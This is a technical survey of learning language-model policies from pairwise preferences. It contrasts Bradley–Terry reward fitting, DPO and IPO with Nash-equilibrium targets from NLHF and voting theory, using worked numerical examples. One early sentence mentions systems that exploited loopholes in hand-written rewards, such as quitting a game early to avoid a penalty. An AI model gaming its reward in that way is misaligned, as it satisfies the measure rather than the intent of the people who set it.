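# Learning from pairwise preferences as a game: Nash equilibrium policies and the limits of direct preference optimisation

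## Comparing two responses, and the game this defines

Learning from pairwise preferences trains a language model on judgements of which of two responses to a prompt is better. It comes late in training, when the model can already continue text and answer questions to some extent, and it shifts the model towards the answers people prefer. Most of the methods belong to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. In RLHF, human judgements replace a reward that an engineer would otherwise have to write down.

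Researchers disagree about how to use the judgements. Some assume that every response has a hidden score and treat the judgements as noisy evidence of it. They estimate the score and then train the model to produce high-scoring responses, or combine the two steps, as in direct preference optimisation (DPO). Others don't assume a score. They treat the judgements as the payoffs of a two-player game and train the model towards the game's Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

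### Collecting comparisons

Engineers turned to comparisons because rewards written by hand often go wrong. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) ask what a suitable reward for a household robot would be, and collect cases of systems that exploited loopholes, such as leaving a game early to avoid a penalty. They trace the use of comparisons in reinforcement learning to two groups who proposed it independently in 2011. Rewards are even harder to write for a language model, because nobody has a formula for what makes an explanation or an apology good. But people are far better at recognising a good answer than at specifying one, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026).

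An annotator reads a prompt and two candidate responses and marks the better one, and the developer stores the prompt, the winner and the loser. Sometimes the annotator ranks a longer list, which the developer then splits into pairs, so a ranking of four responses yields six comparisons. The judge can also be a language model. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) suggests starting from a language model that receives the prompt with both responses and chooses between them, and *Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4 as the judge. The responses often come from the model under training or an earlier version of it. The distribution that supplies them is the sampling distribution, mu.

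All the methods share a preference function, P(y beats y'), which is the probability that a randomly drawn judge prefers response y to response y' for a given prompt. P(y beats y') and P(y' beats y) sum to 1, and a response compared with itself counts as a tie, with probability one half. A probability of 0.8 doesn't distinguish between four judges in five firmly preferring y and every judge leaning towards y and picking it four times in five. A response's average win rate is the probability that it beats a response drawn from the distribution mu. If mu is uniform, this orders the responses as the Borda count does, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it on each ballot.

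A policy is a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability. A language model is a policy in this sense, which is why the same question can get different answers on different days. Preference training starts from a reference policy, the model as it stood beforehand, and developers rarely want to stray far from it. Munos and colleagues give two reasons: estimates of P are more accurate for the kind of response that the reference policy produces, and it may have a record of safe behaviour. So developers charge the trained policy for moving away. The charge is tau times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

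KL(policy, reference) = sum over responses y of policy(y) × log( policy(y) / reference(y) ),

which is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the trained policy concentrates on responses that used to be rare. If the reference policy gives three responses equal probability, a policy that always gives the same one has a divergence of log 3, about 1.1. This charge is the KL penalty, and tau is its weight.

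### Why one score per response cannot express a cycle

The usual route from comparisons to a score is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each response has a score r, and that

P(y beats y') = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y')))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Chess ratings use much the same idea.

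Now take three responses to one prompt, with

P(1 beats 2) = 0.8, P(2 beats 3) = 0.6, P(3 beats 1) = 0.6.

This example, which we call example A, is a preference cycle, a loop in which 1 usually beats 2, 2 usually beats 3 and 3 usually beats 1. No set of scores can reproduce it, under the Bradley–Terry model or any other rule by which the higher score wins more often. Response 1 would need a higher score than 2, response 2 a higher score than 3, and response 3 a higher score than 1. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) gives this proof for a similar cycle. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first two probabilities correspond to score leads of log 4 and log 1.5. Leads add up, so response 1 would lead response 3 by log 6 and beat it with probability 6/7, or about 0.86, far above the 0.4 in example A.

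The cycle in example A can arise even if every individual's preferences are consistent. *Rolling the Dice* (Brandt, 2017), a survey of randomised voting rules, gives the same numbers under other labels, using five voters who each have a consistent ranking. Two rank the responses 1, 2, 3, another two rank them 3, 1, 2, and the last ranks them 2, 3, 1. Four of the five put 1 above 2, three put 2 above 3, and three put 3 above 1, so the combined preferences form a cycle that no single voter has. Psychologists have studied whether individuals also have cyclic preferences since at least Tversky's experiments in 1969, but the argument does not depend on the answer.

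A model can still represent a cycle if it takes both responses as input and returns P directly. Munos and colleagues train such a preference model in place of a reward model. But without a score for each response, it is unclear what a policy should maximise.

### From responses to policies

The game supplies a target. Its first ingredient is an extension of P from single responses to policies. Write pi and pi' for two policies. P(pi beats pi') is the chance that a response drawn from pi wins against a response drawn from pi':

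P(pi beats pi') = sum over y and y' of pi(y) × pi'(y') × P(y beats y').

When there are many prompts, we also average over them. In example A, the policy that gives each response a third of the time beats the policy "always response 1" with probability (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.6) / 3, or about 0.43.

Two players choose policies pi and pi', neither seeing the other's choice. The first receives P(pi beats pi') and the second receives P(pi' beats pi). These payoffs sum to 1, so whatever one player gains, the other loses. The opponent is there to test how a policy would do against the policy most likely to beat it, so a real training run need not include a second player with its own interests.

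A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing only their own policy. Example A has no equilibrium if each player must pick a single response, because the opponent can always switch to the response that beats the first player's, the first player can then do the same, and the switching never ends. If the players can randomise, an equilibrium always exists, by the minimax theorem that von Neumann proved in 1928.

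To see what the theorem adds, suppose that one player, call her Ann, has to announce her policy before her opponent replies. The most she can secure is

max over pi of min over pi' of P(pi beats pi').

If her opponent has to announce first, she can secure

min over pi' of max over pi of P(pi beats pi').

A player does at least as well by replying as by announcing first, so the min-max is at least as large as the max-min. In example A, when each player must choose a single response, the min-max is 0.6 and the max-min is 0.4. Von Neumann proved that the two are equal when both players may randomise. Ann then loses nothing by announcing her probabilities, as long as nobody knows in advance which response will be drawn. This shared value is called the value of the game.

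The value of the game is one half because the game is symmetric. If it is worth v to Ann, it is worth 1 − v to her opponent, since the payoffs sum to 1. Both players choose from the same policies and face the same preference function, so the game must be worth the same to both, which means v = 1 − v and v is one half. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) makes the same argument with payoffs from −1 to 1, where the value is zero. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (2026) derives the value of one half for elections, where the game is called the Condorcet game.

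There is always a policy that wins at least half its comparisons against every other policy, provided the players may use any mixture of the available policies. When both players use this equilibrium policy, neither can do better by switching to another. Swamy and colleagues assume that their set of policies allows such mixtures, and Dudík and colleagues let the players randomise over whole policies. The set of language models with a given architecture may not contain every mixture of its members, so the guarantee is an idealisation for real networks. Under that idealisation, a policy can treat each prompt separately, and an equilibrium over many prompts is an equilibrium for each of them. Most of the theory can therefore be worked out for a single fixed prompt.

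### Example A by hand

In example A, any policy that always gives the same response loses to another response in most comparisons. Always giving response 1 loses to response 3 in 60 per cent of comparisons, always giving response 3 loses to response 2 in 60 per cent, and always giving response 2 loses to response 1 in 80 per cent.

The calculation is easier with margins. The margin of y over y' is P(y beats y') − P(y' beats y), which here is 0.6 for response 1 over 2, 0.2 for 2 over 3, and 0.2 for 3 over 1. The equilibrium policy gives the responses weights w1, w2 and w3, and its margin against each response must be zero or more. The average of these three margins, weighted by w1, w2 and w3, is the policy's margin against itself, which is zero. The policy's margin must therefore be zero against every response to which it gives positive weight.

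It must use all three. Suppose it left one out. Of the two that remain, one usually beats the other, so the policy would have to drop the loser as well, and the response it had left out beats the one it kept. All three margins are therefore zero:

- against response 1: −0.6 × w2 + 0.2 × w3 = 0
- against response 2: 0.6 × w1 − 0.2 × w3 = 0
- against response 3: −0.2 × w1 + 0.2 × w2 = 0

The first line gives w3 = 3 × w2, and the last gives w1 = w2. Since the weights sum to 1, the only equilibrium policy is (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). As a check, its win rate against response 1 is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.5.

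The same algebra gives each response in any three-response cycle a weight proportional to the margin between the other two. Response 3 gets the most because the contest between 1 and 2 is the most lopsided. Surprisingly, this means a response can lose weight by winning more often. If response 1 beat response 2 every time, instead of four times in five, the weights would become 1/7, 1/7 and 5/7. Response 1 would be a stronger choice for an opponent, so it would be more important to play response 3, which beats it.

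The duality gap measures how far a policy is from equilibrium. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, define it as the best opponent's win rate against the policy minus the policy's win rate against that opponent. Since the two win rates sum to 1, the gap is twice the best opponent's win rate, minus 1. It is zero exactly when the policy is at equilibrium.

| Policy in example A | Wins against 1 | Wins against 2 | Wins against 3 | Duality gap |
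|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always response 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Always response 2 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Always response 3 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Each a third of the time | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

Response 1 has the highest average win rate under uniform mu, 0.57, and would win a Borda count, but the equilibrium policy chooses it with probability one fifth.

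### When the equilibrium is a single response, and when there is a penalty

Often no mixing is necessary. If one response is a Condorcet winner, meaning that it beats every other response in more than half of comparisons, the unique equilibrium policy is to always give that response, because any policy that sometimes gives something else loses to it. *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (Brandl and Brandt, 2021) gives an example with 900 voters and three options. 300 voters rank the options 1, 2, 3, another 300 rank them 1, 3, 2, and the rest rank them 2, 3, 1. Option 1 beats each of the others by two to one, so the equilibrium policy always chooses it, even though a third of the voters rank it last. If the Bradley–Terry model holds and a single response has the highest score, that response is also a Condorcet winner, so the game has the same solution as maximising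 the score.

*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) reports simulated elections with 15 voters whose preferences followed a spatial model common in political science. A Condorcet winner existed in 98 per cent of cases with three options and in 59 per cent with fifty. With up to 30 options, the equilibrium gave positive probability to fewer than four of them on average. These figures are at best a hint for language models, which choose among vastly more than fifty responses.

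The equilibrium policy is not always unique. If two responses tie at one half, every mixture of them is an equilibrium. Such cases are rare, and they cannot occur when an odd number of voters have strict preferences.

The KL penalty removes them altogether. In the penalised game each player also pays for moving away from the reference policy:

P_tau(pi beats pi') = P(pi beats pi') − tau × KL(pi, reference) + tau × KL(pi', reference).

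The equilibrium of this game is called the regularised equilibrium, and Munos and colleagues prove that there is exactly one for any preference function. There, the probability of each response is proportional to its reference probability times exp(w / tau), where w is the response's win rate against the equilibrium policy itself. In example A with a uniform reference policy, tau = 0.1 gives about (0.39, 0.17, 0.44), and tau = 0.01 gives about (0.22, 0.18, 0.60), which is close to the unpenalised equilibrium. Because of the penalty, an opponent can win more than half of plain comparisons against the equilibrium policy. For example, an opponent who always gives response 3 wins 52 per cent of the time against the policy for tau = 0.1.

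### From voting theory to language models

The solution is older than these methods. Kreweras first described it in 1965, in voting theory. According to Brandl and colleagues, Kreweras used only the direction of each majority, not its size, which would give each response in example A a probability of one third. Fishburn (1984) arrived at the idea independently in *Probabilistic Social Choice Based on Simple Voting Comparisons* and studied in detail a form that accounts for the size of the majorities. Fishburn's procedure uses the ballots to build a lottery that is "socially as preferred as every other lottery", then draws the winner from it. Voting theorists call such a lottery maximal. Political scientists, economists, mathematicians and computer scientists rediscovered the solution or close variants between 1992 and 2010.

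Dudík and colleagues came to it from web search. A search engine can interleave two rankings of the same pages and see which ranking the user's clicks favour. This compares the two rankings without giving either an absolute grade. Earlier work on learning from such duels had mostly assumed that a Condorcet winner exists. Dudík and colleagues dropped that assumption, let the learner randomise, and named the result the von Neumann winner. Swamy and colleagues call it the minimax winner.

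In principle, a maximal lottery can be found by asking voters only to choose between two options at a time. Brandl and Brandt imagine an urn full of balls, each labelled with one option. At each step, a random voter draws two balls, labels both with the option they prefer, and puts them back. Occasionally, a random ball gets a random label, so that no option disappears for good. If the urn is large and the random relabelling rare, the long-run frequencies of the winning options come close to a maximal lottery.

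In reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues gave an algorithm for the von Neumann winner in 2022, but it is too slow to run in general. Wang and colleagues showed in 2023 that the problem reduces to finding equilibria in a class of games for which learning algorithms already existed. Munos and colleagues applied the idea to language models in a paper first circulated the same year. They named the approach Nash learning from human feedback and tried it on text summarisation.

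## The case for a single reward and direct preference optimisation

Scoring each response has practical advantages over treating preferences as a game. A response's score doesn't depend on what it is compared with, so a developer can tell whether a model is improving without choosing an opponent for it. The Bradley–Terry model also allows annotators to disagree and make mistakes, as long as the probability that they prefer one response to another is a logistic function of the difference between the two scores.

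With DPO, this approach also takes little computation. Before DPO, developers trained a reward model on the comparisons and then used reinforcement learning to improve the policy, generating new responses throughout training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, described this procedure as complex and often unstable, and replaced it with a single loss that a developer minimises on the stored comparisons, as in ordinary supervised learning. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, described DPO as the most widely used method that skips the reward model.

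### From a reward to a loss

Take one prompt, and suppose for the moment that the reward r(y) of every response is known. The developer wants a high average reward without straying far from the reference policy:

max over pi of [ sum over y of pi(y) × r(y) − tau × KL(pi, reference) ].

The solution is

pi\*(y) = reference(y) × exp(r(y) / tau) / Z,

where Z is the sum of reference(y) × exp(r(y) / tau) over all responses and makes the probabilities add up to 1. If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and their rewards differ by 0.2, then with tau = 0.1 the better one becomes e² times as likely as the other, or about 7.4 times.

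To see why this is the maximum, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(y) = tau × log( pi\*(y) / reference(y) ) + tau × log Z.

Substituting this into the objective gives tau × log Z − tau × KL(pi, pi\*). Only the second term depends on pi, and it is zero only when pi equals pi\*.

The formula for pi\* is of little direct use, because Z is a sum over every possible response and nobody can compute it for a language model. But Z is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences. Write s(y) = tau × log( pi(y) / reference(y) ) for the implicit reward of a policy pi. The model then becomes a statement about the policy alone:

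P(y beats y') = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(y) − s(y')))).

DPO chooses the policy that makes the recorded judgements most likely under this formula. For a comparison with winner y and loser y', the loss is

log( 1 + exp(−(s(y) − s(y'))) ).

Training starts at the reference policy, where every implicit reward is zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The loss falls as the winner becomes more likely relative to the loser.

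Writing the reward in this form does not limit which preferences or best policies it can represent. Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt changes neither the preferences nor the best policy, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that each family of rewards that differ only by such constants contains exactly one of the form tau × log( pi / reference ).

### If the Bradley–Terry model holds

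With unlimited comparisons and a policy that can assign any probabilities, DPO then finds the policy that maximises the penalised reward. If the true probability that y wins a pair is p and the policy implies a probability q, the average loss on that pair is −p × log q − (1 − p) × log(1 − q), which is smallest when q = p. The reward-based optimum pi\* achieves q = p on every pair at once. No other policy does, because the differences in implicit reward determine the policy.

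The sampling distribution mu only determines how much weight each pair gets. Since pi\* is best on every pair, the weights make no difference, provided mu gives every response some probability. Mu matters more when data is limited. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that the number of comparisons needed depends on how clearly winners beat losers and on how well the comparisons connect the responses.

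Pukdee and colleagues also point out that preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model exactly if the winners in a dataset come from one distribution and the losers come independently from another. The score of a response is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability as a winner to its probability as a loser. A developer can arrange this by pairing outputs from a good generator and a bad one and always labelling the good generator's output as the winner. These scores describe the difference between the two generators, which may not be what people care about.

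### If the model fails

Shirali and colleagues prove that when people's tastes differ, their combined preferences generally don't follow a Bradley–Terry model, even if each person's preferences do. In that case there is no true score for DPO to recover.

DPO still agrees with the two-step method, as long as the policy class is unrestricted. In *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024), Tang, Guo and colleagues prove this for a family of losses. For each loss, the policy that minimises it is the best KL-penalised policy for the reward that would minimise the corresponding reward-model loss. The policy DPO returns therefore depends on which scores fit the data best.

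Pukdee and colleagues show that the best-fitting scores minimise the KL divergence between the true and the predicted outcome of a comparison, averaged over pairs according to how often the data compare them. In geometric terms, fitting projects the preference function onto the set of functions that a Bradley–Terry model can express. At the minimum, the scores satisfy one equation for each response y:

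sum over y' of mu(y') / (1 + exp(−(s(y) − s(y')))) = average win rate of y.

The left-hand side is the same increasing function of s(y) for every response, so a response with a higher average win rate gets a higher score. When mu is uniform, this ranking matches the Borda count. Shirali and colleagues state this result for DPO, adapting earlier work on reward models. The ranking applies to the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one, so a response with a high win rate can stay rare if the reference policy almost never produced it.

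The weights in mu now matter even with unlimited data. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of user and three responses. One type assigns the responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other assigns 3, 9 and 4. Response 2 narrowly beats both of the others across the population. If responses 1 and 2 are equally common in the data and response 3 makes up 2 per cent, DPO favours response 2. If response 3 makes up 4 per cent, DPO favours response 1, because response 1 does better against response 3 than response 2 does. They also find that a moderate change in how often the alternatives appear changes the Borda count winner in a Pew survey question about buying an electric car.

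In example A with uniform mu, the fitted scores are about 0.27, −0.27 and 0. The fitted model predicts the right winner only between responses 1 and 2. It predicts that response 1 beats response 3 in 57 per cent of comparisons and that response 3 beats response 2 equally often, but the true figure is 40 per cent in both cases. With a uniform reference policy and tau = 0.1, DPO returns about (0.93, 0.004, 0.06), and an opponent who always gives response 3 beats this policy about 59 per cent of the time.

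Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure how far a preference function is from fitting any Bradley–Terry model. Under such a model, the log-odds of a comparison, log( P / (1 − P) ), equal the difference between the two responses' scores, so the log-odds around any three responses, from 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1, must add up to zero. In example A they add up to log 4 + log 1.5 + log 1.5 = log 9, about 2.2. The triangle-curl is the average square of this sum when the three responses are drawn independently from mu, and it is zero exactly when the Bradley–Terry model holds.

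The triangle-curl can be positive without a preference cycle. Suppose that 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 1 beats 3, each with probability 0.8. These preferences rank 1 first, 2 second and 3 third, but given the first two probabilities, the Bradley–Terry model requires 1 to beat 3 with probability 16/17, or about 0.94.

Wills and colleagues use the triangle-curl to bound DPO's excess loss, which is its average loss minus the lowest that any predictor could reach, including predictors that look at both responses together. If the scores are unrestricted, the best fit has an excess loss of at most the triangle-curl divided by 24. If all true and predicted probabilities lie between delta and 1 − delta, the excess loss is at least delta² / 6 times the triangle-curl, however large the network. In example A, the triangle-curl is about 1.07, the lower bound is about 0.007, the upper bound is about 0.045,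 and the actual excess loss is about 0.040. The theory excludes pairs on which all judges agree, because their log-odds are infinite.

A loss is hard to interpret on its own, so Wills and colleagues relate it to contextual preference accuracy, the proportion of comparisons in which the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the other's is higher under the policy than under the reference policy. This accuracy falls short of the best possible by at most the square root of twice the excess loss. In example A, a predictor that always picked the majority's choice between two different responses would agree with a random judge 67 per cent of the time. The best ranking of the three responses would agree 60 per cent of the time, and DPO's ranking agrees 53 per cent of the time. Wills and colleagues point out that even perfect accuracy wouldn't guarantee better answers, since the preferred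 response can remain the less likely of the two, and both can lose probability to other responses.

### More votes, more voters and more stages

Even when the Bradley–Terry model fails, DPO has two advantages over the equilibrium. One is monotonicity, which means that if some judges move a response up and nothing else changes, its probability never falls. Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026) prove in *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* that DPO is monotonic at every tau. The regularised equilibrium is guaranteed to be monotonic only if tau is at least 3/8, or at least 1/8 if every judge ranks all the responses. Munos and colleagues reported their experiments with tau = 0.008, which is below both thresholds. In example A, if response 1 instead beat response 2 every time, the unpenalised equilibrium would give response 1 less weight,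 whereas DPO would raise its probability from 0.93 to more than 0.99.

The other advantage of DPO is that the order of the data doesn't matter when training in stages, with the output of one stage as the reference policy for the next. Each batch of comparisons multiplies the probabilities by factors that depend only on that batch, so two batches give the same result in either order. For the regularised equilibrium, the factors also depend on the equilibrium policy, so the order can matter a great deal. Holliday and colleagues computed both methods' policies on CoVal, an OpenAI dataset with 1,399 sets of four responses, each set ranked by about 17 people. With tau = 0.01, they could split the voters into two batches whose order changed the equilibrium noticeably for at least 18 per cent of the sets. In half of those cases, swapping the batches moved at least 35 per cent of the probability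 to other responses.

Under DPO, adding a voter who ranks a response first can make that response less likely, which never happens under a standard randomised version of the Borda count. DPO therefore shares the Borda count's ordering but not all of its behaviour. In one CoVal example, with the language model Mistral Nemo as the reference policy and tau = 0.1, one extra voter cut the probability of their own favourite from 0.87 to 0.27. The extra voter also ranks the remaining responses, which can shift the fitted scores towards a rival, and a small tau magnifies the shift. The regularised equilibrium has the same defect at every tau, so this is no reason to prefer it to DPO. With a uniform reference policy, Holliday and colleagues found only negligible violations of this kind by DPO on these data.

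### If the network cannot express the best policy

The derivation of DPO assumes that the policy can assign any probabilities to responses. Real networks have far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so changing the probability of one response changes others. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO can fail under this constraint even if the Bradley–Terry model holds perfectly and the data are unlimited.

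Their example has three responses with rewards 2, 3 and 1, a uniform reference policy, and a policy with a single parameter theta. The policy's probabilities are proportional to exp(theta), exp(−theta) and 1, so it can make response 1 more likely only by making response 2, the best one, less likely. Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between responses 1 and 3. Response 1 usually wins, so DPO raises theta. With tau = 5, the policy becomes about (0.40, 0.27, 0.33), and the average reward falls from 2 to 1.94. If most comparisons had been between responses 1 and 2, DPO would have lowered theta and the average reward would have risen.

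The two-step method avoids this problem if its reward model is accurate. It maximises the penalised reward over theta, and since theta = 0 (the reference policy) is always available, the average reward cannot fall below that of the reference policy. Gopalan and colleagues conclude that DPO should ignore any part of the reward that would not affect the two-step solution. Their fix, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of every response in the dataset, to account for the parts of the reward that the policy cannot express. A penalty restricts these numbers to combinations that leave the two-step solution unchanged. The supporting theory is for large tau, where the policy stays close to the reference.

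Gopalan and colleagues tested the repair, AuxDPO, on three small models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and then tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as law and chemistry. Accuracy was 25 per cent before training, 27 per cent after DPO and 39 per cent after AuxDPO. When they trained on MMLU-Pro itself, accuracy was 47 per cent with DPO and 52 per cent with AuxDPO. These gains are large, but they don't directly test the theory, which is about reward rather than correct answers.

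Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, prove that with unlimited data, the two-step method, which trains a separate reward model first, does at least as well as DPO when only the policy class is too small, and that DPO does at least as well when only the reward model is too small. They expect the policy to be the more common problem, because a language model generates its response one token at a time and each choice must account for how the rest will turn out, whereas a reward model scores the finished text.

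Learning a separate reward model can also require less data than DPO. Shi and colleagues construct a task with d features, only k of which affect the reward. With n comparisons, DPO's error is at least of order d / n, while reward learning can reduce the error to roughly √(k log d / n). When d is large and k is small, reward learning has the lower error until n becomes very large. This advantage depends on the reward having this simple structure and on the reward model exploiting it.

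### Identity preference optimisation

DPO has another weakness when all the recorded judgements on a pair agree. This can easily happen: if each judge has a 0.8 probability of choosing the better response, three judges will all choose it about half the time. The loss then keeps falling as the gap in implicit reward grows, and unless something else in the data limits the gap, the probability of the losing response tends to zero for any tau. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that the KL penalty has no effect in this case. They suggest that the two-step method suffers less because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite.

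Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the log-odds. When the Bradley–Terry model holds, DPO maximises the average log-odds of winning against mu, minus the KL penalty. On this scale, an increase from 0.98 to 0.99 counts as much as one from 0.5 to 0.67, and certainty counts as infinitely good. They therefore maximise the probability of winning itself:

max over pi of [ P(pi beats mu) − tau × KL(pi, reference) ].

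They call the method identity preference optimisation (IPO), because it applies the identity function to the probability in place of the log-odds. In the language of games, IPO finds the best reply to an opponent who always plays mu, with a charge for leaving the reference policy. The reward of a response is its average win rate, so the solution follows from the formula for pi\*:

pi(y) is proportional to reference(y) × exp( average win rate of y / tau ).

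This holds for any preference function. Since win rates lie between 0 and 1, the odds of one response against another can grow by a factor of at most exp(1 / tau), even when the judges are unanimous.

IPO can also learn directly from stored comparisons. For a pair y and y', let h be log( pi(y) / reference(y) ) − log( pi(y') / reference(y') ), and let I be 1 if y won and 0 if it lost. The loss is (h − I / tau)². A single win or loss can replace an average win rate in this loss because h is a term for y minus a term for y', so averaging over many pairs leaves only each response's average win rate against mu. Azar and colleagues prove that the minimiser is unique if mu and the reference policy give positive probability to the same responses. DPO's fitted scores also depend on the preferences only through these win rates, so neither loss can return the equilibrium for every preference function.

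In example A the average win rates are 0.567, 0.433 and 0.5. With uniform mu and a uniform reference policy, the policies for tau = 0.1 are as follows.

| Policy for tau = 0.1 | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Win rate of "always response 3" against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.93 | 0.004 | 0.06 | 59% |
| IPO | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 54% |
| Regularised equilibrium | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.44 | 52% |

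DPO and IPO differ here mainly in scale. Near one half, a small change in probability changes the log-odds by about four times as much, so DPO with tau = 0.1 gives nearly the same policy as IPO with tau = 0.025. This fits what Tang and colleagues found when they trained language models to summarise text, where several losses of this kind performed similarly once tau was tuned for each. As tau shrinks, both methods approach the policy of always giving response 1. This policy is the best reply to an opponent who picks among the three responses at random, but it usually loses to response 3.

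## The case for the equilibrium as the target

An equilibrium policy has no rival that usually beats it, unlike the policies that DPO and IPO approach in example A. Munos et al. and Swamy et al. argue that preference training should aim for this policy, partly because of what a preference function can represent and partly because of how the resulting policy behaves when people disagree. Voting theorists have made other arguments for it, most of them before language models existed.

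### Learning preferences without scores

A preference model can represent cycles, and it also depends less than a reward model on which pairs the developer collected. Munos and colleagues prove that whenever the Bradley–Terry model fits imperfectly, some other sampling distribution over the same responses leads to different scores, even with unlimited data. The fitted scores reproduce each response's average win rate against the sampling distribution mu. If they mispredict how often y beats y', and y' then becomes more common in the data, the true average win rate of y and the predicted one change by different amounts, so the old scores no longer fit.

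A preference model has no such problem, because its best prediction for a pair is the proportion of judges who choose y over y', however often the pair appears. The sampling distribution still matters when data are limited, since estimates for rare pairs are poor. But a developer who trains in several rounds can keep the preference model and add new comparisons to it, whereas they must refit a reward model each time the responses change. The gain in accuracy may be small. When Munos and colleagues trained both kinds of model to judge summaries, the preference model agreed with people about 78 per cent of the time at its best and the reward model about 76 per cent.

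### A small change in the mix of judges

To compare the resulting policies, Munos and colleagues imagine three responses and three types of judge. Type 1 prefers response 2 to response 1, type 2 prefers response 1 to response 3, and type 3 prefers response 3 to response 2. Each type is indifferent between the responses in any other pair and picks at random. No type has cyclic preferences, but if the types are equally common, response 2 beats 1, response 1 beats 3 and response 3 beats 2, each with probability 2/3.

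Now let type 1 make up 1/3 − epsilon of the judges, and the other two types 1/3 + epsilon/2 each. The probabilities become

P(2 beats 1) = 2/3 − epsilon/2, P(1 beats 3) = 2/3 + epsilon/4, P(3 beats 2) = 2/3 + epsilon/4.

With uniform mu, the average win rates of responses 1, 2 and 3 are 1/2 + epsilon/4, 1/2 − epsilon/4 and 1/2. If epsilon is slightly positive, response 1 has the highest reward, and if it is slightly negative, response 2 does. Without a KL penalty, the reward-maximising policy jumps from always giving response 1 to always giving response 2 when epsilon goes from positive to negative.

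The equilibrium moves smoothly. The three margins are 1/3 − epsilon for response 2 over 1, and 1/3 + epsilon/2 for each of the other two contests. Weighting each response by the margin between the other two gives the equilibrium policy

(1/3 + epsilon/2, 1/3 + epsilon/2, 1/3 − epsilon).

At epsilon = 0.01 this is about (0.338, 0.338, 0.323). Munos and colleagues conclude that the equilibrium reflects the judges' diversity better and is less sensitive to the exact mix.

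The example is less general than it looks. DPO's policy jumps only when the penalty is negligible. With tau = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, DPO returns about (0.37, 0.30, 0.33) at epsilon = 0.01, and changing epsilon to −0.01 only swaps the first two numbers. The equilibrium can jump too. In example A, if P(3 beats 1) is 0.51 instead of 0.6, the equilibrium policy is about (0.24, 0.02, 0.73). If P(3 beats 1) is 0.49, response 1 is a Condorcet winner and gets all the probability.

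Swamy and colleagues make a similar argument about a population split evenly between two responses. A tiny error in the scores would lead a reward-maximising policy to give one response almost exclusively, leaving half the people dissatisfied. But the unpenalised equilibrium has the same problem. A tiny error in the preference function would make one response appear to have, say, 51 per cent support, and the equilibrium policy would then always give that response.

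The equilibrium weights do not measure each response's share of supporters. In the example of Munos and colleagues, response 3 loses probability when type 1 becomes rarer, even though type 1 favours response 2.

### When the Bradley–Terry model holds

If the Bradley–Terry model holds and the policy can take any form, the response with the highest score is best by either standard. Munos and colleagues show that the standards can disagree when the policy is restricted. In their example, the available policies are those that give response 1 exactly twice the probability of response 2. Responses 1, 2 and 3 have scores of 0, log 9 and log 2, so response 2 beats response 1 in 90 per cent of comparisons and response 3 in 82 per cent, and response 3 beats response 1 in 67 per cent.

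Among these policies, (2/3, 1/3, 0) has the highest average score, (log 9)/3 or about 0.73. Always giving response 3 scores only log 2, about 0.69, but it beats the higher-scoring policy in 50 out of 99 comparisons.

The reason is that a large lead in score counts in full towards the average score, while the probability of winning levels off as the lead grows. Because response 1 appears twice as often as response 2 in the mixed policy, the mixture is worthwhile only if response 2's advantage over response 3 is more than twice response 3's advantage over response 1. This condition holds when advantage is measured in scores (1.50 against 0.69), but not when it is measured as win probability above one half (0.32 against 0.17).

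A KL penalty can also act as a softer restriction. Munos and colleagues sketch a version in which a heavy penalty keeps responses 1 and 2 close to the two-to-one ratio. Since real training involves both a limited network and a penalty, the targets can differ even with perfect Bradley–Terry preferences. The winning margin in this example is only about half a percentage point, so it doesn't show that the difference is large in practice.

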